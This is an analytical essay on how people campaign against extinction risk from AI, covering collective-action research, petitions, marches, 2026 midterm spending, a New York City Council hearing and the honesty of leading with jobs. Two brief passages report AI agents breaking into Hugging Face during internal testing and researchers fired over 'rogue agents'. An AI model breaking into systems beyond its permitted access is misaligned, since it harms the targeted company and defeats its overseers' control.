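In 2008 the social psychologists Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears proposed a model of why people take part in collective action. People are more likely to do so if they identify with a group, feel that it has been treated unjustly, and believe that it can change things by acting together. Identity matters most in the model, because people who identify with a group are also quicker to get angry on its behalf and to believe in its strength.

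The same paper pooled 182 results from earlier studies. Identity had an average correlation of 0.38 with collective action, injustice 0.35 and efficacy 0.34, so each accounts for roughly 12 to 14 per cent of the variation in collective action. Feeling angry about an injustice predicted action better than judging something to be unfair. Identifying with a movement, such as feminism, predicted action better than belonging to the group the movement represents. In 2021 Maximilian Agostini and van Zomeren pooled about 400 samples totalling more than 120,000 people. The three motives again correlated with collective action, as did a fourth, moral conviction. Many of the studies in both papers measured what people said they would do, and most can't show that the motive came before the action.

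A town fighting a data centre meets all the model's conditions. The residents already think of themselves as a community, they can blame a particular company for their electricity bills, and a vote can stop construction. Extinction fits the model less easily because it threatens everyone, and few people feel they belong to "humanity" in the way they belong to a union or a town. Nobody has yet suffered the harm, either. But Coxon's complaint that the companies are gambling with people's lives does describe an injustice, since the people at risk never agreed to it.

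Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* avoids the problem of identity by using existing groups. The form for its London march on 5 December 2026 lets people choose a bloc to march with, such as climate, trade union, student or anti-racist.

### Convinced but not frightened

One layperson with a degree in computer science wrote online that they were not yet frightened enough. They accept that superintelligence may come very soon, that nobody will ever be able to trust it, and that it could kill everyone if it decided to, but they doubt that it would. They imagine its goals drifting indefinitely, and expect humanity to fare like the peoples of Siberia, who suffered terribly when the Russians arrived but mostly survived.

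This person rejects only the last step of the argument. The rest still describes an existential risk, because the term includes a permanent loss of human control. They had also tried several times that year to be useful in communication and politics, but the gloom among the people they wanted to join put them off. If they believed there was a 99.5 per cent chance of death, they probably wouldn't bother. They needed to believe that the right decisions could improve the odds.

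People can act on a serious risk without fearing it, as they do when they buy fire insurance. Fear is not one of the motives in van Zomeren's model either.

Fear may still be what first draws people's attention, as it was for Emma, the London bartender who joined Pull The Plug after a summer of alarming news. Nobody seems to have compared people who campaign about AI with people who share their beliefs but do not campaign. Until someone does, it will be hard to tell whether frightening laypeople would make them do more.

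### Letters, petitions and marches

Contacting a legislator is among the easiest things a concerned person can do, and there is experimental evidence that it works. In a study published in 2015, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which Michigan legislators would get calls from their constituents about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. Legislators would probably be harder to sway on an AI bill, because wealthy companies may oppose it, while an anti-bullying bill has few such opponents.

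ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, does much of its lobbying in person. Between late 2024 and May 2025 it briefed more than 70 members of Britain's legislatures about the risk of extinction from AI, and by December 2025 more than 100 had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The government had not introduced a bill for such rules by the end of 2025. The list of supporters shows that politicians will publicly support the concern when someone explains it to them, though this is a much smaller commitment than voting for a law.

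Signing a petition or open letter takes even less effort. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 800 public figures signed around its launch, and the total number of signatures later passed 100,000. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence eleven months after the statement was published. The similarity between the two proposals is only weak evidence that the statement led to the bill.

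After Coxon's resignation, a woman called Courtney wrote a petition to the Senate, saying she was "horrified". By 18 September it had 645 signatures (Resistbot's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*). A petition that small is easy to ignore in a country of 340 million people, though anyone who wanted to sign one that week had others to choose from.

PauseAI's British branch began in 2023 with two people outside Google DeepMind's London office. More than 300 people joined the London march of February 2026, and hundreds marched to Downing Street on 21 November, according to Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026). Tens of thousands of people had signed up, but fewer than one in twenty of them came to the November march, even if 900 people marched and only 20,000 had signed up. Many of them may live far from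 London, and giving an email address takes only a minute.

In Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, a 33-year-old marcher called Chris admitted that his fears sounded "very crazy and very science fiction". No pause followed the march. A few hundred people can get a cause into the news and meet others who share it, but they can do little to threaten a government's majority.

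### The midterm elections and a hearing in New York

Two funding networks fought over AI policy in the American midterms of November 2026. Public First, which is separate from the polling company of that name, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter rules. Its backers include Anthropic, so some of its money also came from the AI industry. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 10 of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, as did 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed.

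Those success rates, 59 and 85 per cent, mean little, because Leading the Future gave money to many candidates who were going to win anyway. Close races are more informative. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races with a result by the next morning, and the side that crypto and AI groups had backed lost nine. But her count combines two industries, and Democrats were winning almost everywhere that night. Advocates of regulation also lost a race they had spent heavily on. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a primary there in June even though Public First spent $15 million to help him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him.

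In an exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or a major factor in their decision, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. The question combined AI and data centres, and voters may well say the same of several other issues. Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio used voters' unease about data centres to defeat Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Voters also decided about 45 local measures on data centres and passed about 33 that restrict them, as Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

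Two days after the Democrats won both houses of Congress, both versions of the Sanders and Casar bill were still in committee, although Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted a pause and a ban on superintelligence to top the party's agenda (The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, members will have to reintroduce it. After passing both houses, it would need the signature of a president who calls fears about AI a hoax, or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

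A city council is easier to reach. On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council held a hearing on AI risk, with 14 panels and dozens of speakers planned (Dugan, *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*). Council speaker Julie Menin said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear only after the council threatened to subpoena them. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI did not attend despite a subpoena (Ya Libnan, *AI researcher warns 'we are racing to build and grow our own adversary'*, 2026).

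Menin asked each company to estimate how likely the worst case was. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 per cent because none of these was acceptable. She added that companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that people can control them. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that Menin called the answer "flippant at best". But the answer was useful because Dwyer gave it under oath, and anyone can now ask OpenAI for its extremely strong case that people can control the next model it trains.

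The council was considering bills to require disclosure and outside approval of AI systems, protect whistleblowers and create a city-run "kill switch". It does not seem to have voted on them since. A city can set conditions for AI used within its borders, but it has little power over what a company trains in California.

### Working in the field, and dissent inside the companies

Some people change jobs to work on AI safety. Stephen McAleese, who writes about the subject, estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked on it full time, roughly 600 of them in technical research. In a field that small, one good researcher or lawyer can make a noticeable difference, which partly answers Olson's problem. But there are few jobs, and the layperson who isn't frightened was concerned that the field makes poor use of people who know politics, law or communication better than neural networks. It is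 also hard to tell what the work has achieved, because nobody can observe the disasters it may have prevented.

Employees of AI companies have more influence than outsiders because they know what the companies are building and are expensive to replace. Several of them publicly supported the Sanders and Casar bill in September 2026. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence might turn out wonderfully or terribly, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, said that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the present path (Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

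Both men were asking Congress to outlaw something their employers are trying to build, which makes them more credible than an outsider with nothing to lose. A handful of supporters is still a very small share of the companies' staff, and the silence of the rest is hard to interpret because some disagree with the two men and others may fear for their jobs. According to Dugan, OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. When the council asked about the firings, Dwyer said she had not been involved in the decision and that OpenAI has strong policies against retaliation towards employees who report safety concerns.

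Coxon's resignation had the largest visible consequences of any such act. But a politician or executive who was already about to speak may have chosen that week because many people were paying attention.

### The people most ready to act

Campaigners with little money need to know whom to approach first. The Seismic Foundation used a June 2025 survey to look for these people. It covered about 2,000 adults in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues describe the method.

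1. Respondents saw 15 pairs of opposite statements and marked where they stood between the two.
2. The researchers combined answers that tended to go together into a smaller number of scales, a technique called principal component analysis. This stops five similar questions from counting five times.
3. A computer program then sorted people into clusters with similar scores. It used a Gaussian mixture model, which allows clusters to differ in size and shape.
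4. The researchers settled on 20 clusters using the Bayesian information criterion, −2 ln *L* + *k* ln *n*. Here *L* measures how well the model fits the answers, *k* is the number of quantities it has to estimate and *n* is the number of respondents. A lower score is better, so an extra cluster has to improve the fit enough to justify itself.
5. They picked out five clusters whose members worried more about AI, or felt their jobs were more exposed to it, and were also more inclined to take civic action.

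Trippenbach and colleagues recommend two of the five groups. The first, Tech-Positive Urbanites, includes an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries. Most have mid-level office jobs, often technical ones. They use AI eagerly and trust it more than most people do, but they are twice as likely as the average respondent to think it could soon do almost all of their job. They also protest far more often than their fellow citizens. A campaign that told them AI was useless would probably alienate them.

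The second group, the World Guardians, includes an estimated 31.2 million people. They tend to be older, richer and socially progressive, and they vote and sign petitions. They worry less about their own jobs than about the next generation, the climate and the use of AI in war. Sixty per cent think AI is regulated too little. Together the two groups make up roughly one adult in nine.

The researchers chose these clusters partly because their members were inclined to act, so it is unsurprising that the groups look ready to act. A fairer test would sort a new sample of people in the same way and then count how many attended an event. The average cluster has only about 500 members across the five countries, or about 100 per country. The later test of 18 messages reported results by age, sex and vote, but not for these two groups, so it can't show which argument would persuade a World Guardian.

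### Whether laws about jobs and children would reduce the larger risk

Trippenbach and colleagues expect public pressure over jobs and children to produce some laws that also guard against catastrophe. As a precedent, they mention how separate worries about air, wildlife and energy merged into concern for "the environment". They present the comparison as helpful but do not claim that it predicts what will happen with AI.

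The plan depends on which laws get passed. The July 2026 incident is a useful test case, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, before any public release.

| Law | Near-term harm that might prompt it | What it would do about loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Age limits on chatbots | Suicides of teenagers | Almost nothing |
| Limits on data centres | Electricity bills, noise | Might slow AI development a little, unless companies build elsewhere |
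| Testing before release | Suicides, bad advice | Would catch some dangerous systems, but not one that does damage before release |
| Liability for harm | Suicides, lost savings | Would make companies more careful about small disasters, though nobody could sue after the largest one |
| Independent audits | Bias, fraud | Could help a lot if auditors see systems still in development |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Any concealed harm | Would help outsiders learn about dangerous systems early |

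Trippenbach and colleagues accept that a campaign could stall in the first row. Parental controls might satisfy people and reduce public pressure, or the industry might persuade them that the whole subject is a moral panic.

In November 2026, New York City's council voted 44 to 5 to ban companies from using personal data to set a different price for each customer, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation (Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*). This near-term law may be a good one, but it does nothing to keep AI under human control.

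The votes on data centres have a similar weakness. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* points out that they were mostly about utility bills and noise. A company could settle such complaints by paying residents, and Trump has already told data centres to pay energy dividends to the people who live near them. If residents accept the money and stop objecting, the risk of extinction will not change.

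Someone has to deliberately connect opposition to data centres with concern about superintelligence. Sanders tried in November with a single statement, quoted by Common Dreams, that called for a national halt to new data centres, a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. It is still unknown whether voters who want the halt on data centres will also support the ban.

### Whether it is honest to lead with jobs

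A campaigner who worries most about extinction from AI but gives speeches about unemployment isn't lying if she also thinks unemployment matters. Similarly, a doctor may warn a teenager that smoking stains the teeth, knowing that lung cancer is worse, because the teenager cares about his teeth. She would be deceiving him only if she didn't believe the claim about teeth, or denied the cancer risk when he asked.

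The campaigner can use a similar test and ask whether her audience would feel cheated if they learned her main reason. A union that joined her to protect its members' wages might feel cheated if she later agreed to a deal that slowed superintelligence but did nothing for wages. She could avoid this by saying early on that she has a larger worry too. Hiding it would also be risky, because a journalist or an opponent could reveal it at a bad time and make her concern for workers look insincere.

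People who speak plainly about extinction can mislead too. Hubinger put the chance of extinction at more than 10 per cent within the next decade, which runs to 2036. Foot's article reported this as a 10 per cent chance "by the end of the decade". Food & Water Watch's *Congress*, a petition for the superintelligence ban, says that top AI scientists put the risk above 10 per cent. Some do, but the median estimate among researchers in the 2023 survey was 5 per cent.

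How much a campaigner must explain to be honest also depends on what they are asking for. Concern for children is an adequate reason for safety tests on chatbots, so a campaigner can argue for the tests without mentioning extinction. But it is a poor reason for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and legislators who hear only about chatbots will reasonably propose something milder. A group that wants the ban therefore has to explain what the ban is for, even if it loses some listeners.

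### How far a plain warning reaches

Trippenbach and colleagues use Google searches to argue that a great many people who are concerned about AI don't go on to act. Searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly when researchers and executives signed the 2023 statement on AI risk and otherwise stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine. They acknowledge that search figures fluctuate with the news and don't reliably predict lasting action.

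Their data also stop a year before Coxon resigned. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, had been giving the same warning since 2023, and told Foot that in September 2026 "suddenly the message clicks". The content had hardly changed, but people were now hearing it from someone who had just left one of the companies, weeks after AI agents had broken into a real company. Plain talk of extinction may reach many more people after such events than in an ordinary month. If so, a group could campaign on jobs most of the time and be ready to speak about extinction when the public is listening.

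### *The Day After*

The best-known attempt to show extinction-scale danger to a mass audience is *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million Americans watched it on ABC on 20 November 1983. Trippenbach and colleagues list it among films that mobilised the public.

The size of the audience is strong evidence that people will watch a story about mass death, at least when it happens to families in a recognisable town. The evidence that the film changed their minds is much weaker. William Adams and colleagues surveyed Americans shortly before and after the broadcast and found little overall change in their views on nuclear policy. Newspapers had been arguing about the film for weeks, so some of its effect may have come before the first survey. Opinion also had limited room to move, since most Americans already supported a freeze on nuclear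 weapons.

The film also cannot have created the movement against nuclear weapons. Up to a million people had already demonstrated in New York's Central Park in June 1982, and the House of Representatives had passed a resolution for a freeze in May 1983. In the short run, policy went against the movement, and new American missiles began arriving in West Germany within days of the broadcast.

The claim that the film affected policy rests largely on one viewer, Ronald Reagan, who saw it in advance and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a class of missiles. But Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons long before 1983, and in the same diary entry he concluded that the country needed a deterrent as well as a way to prevent nuclear war. He also needed a Soviet leader willing to sign, and Mikhail Gorbachev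 did not come to power until 1985.
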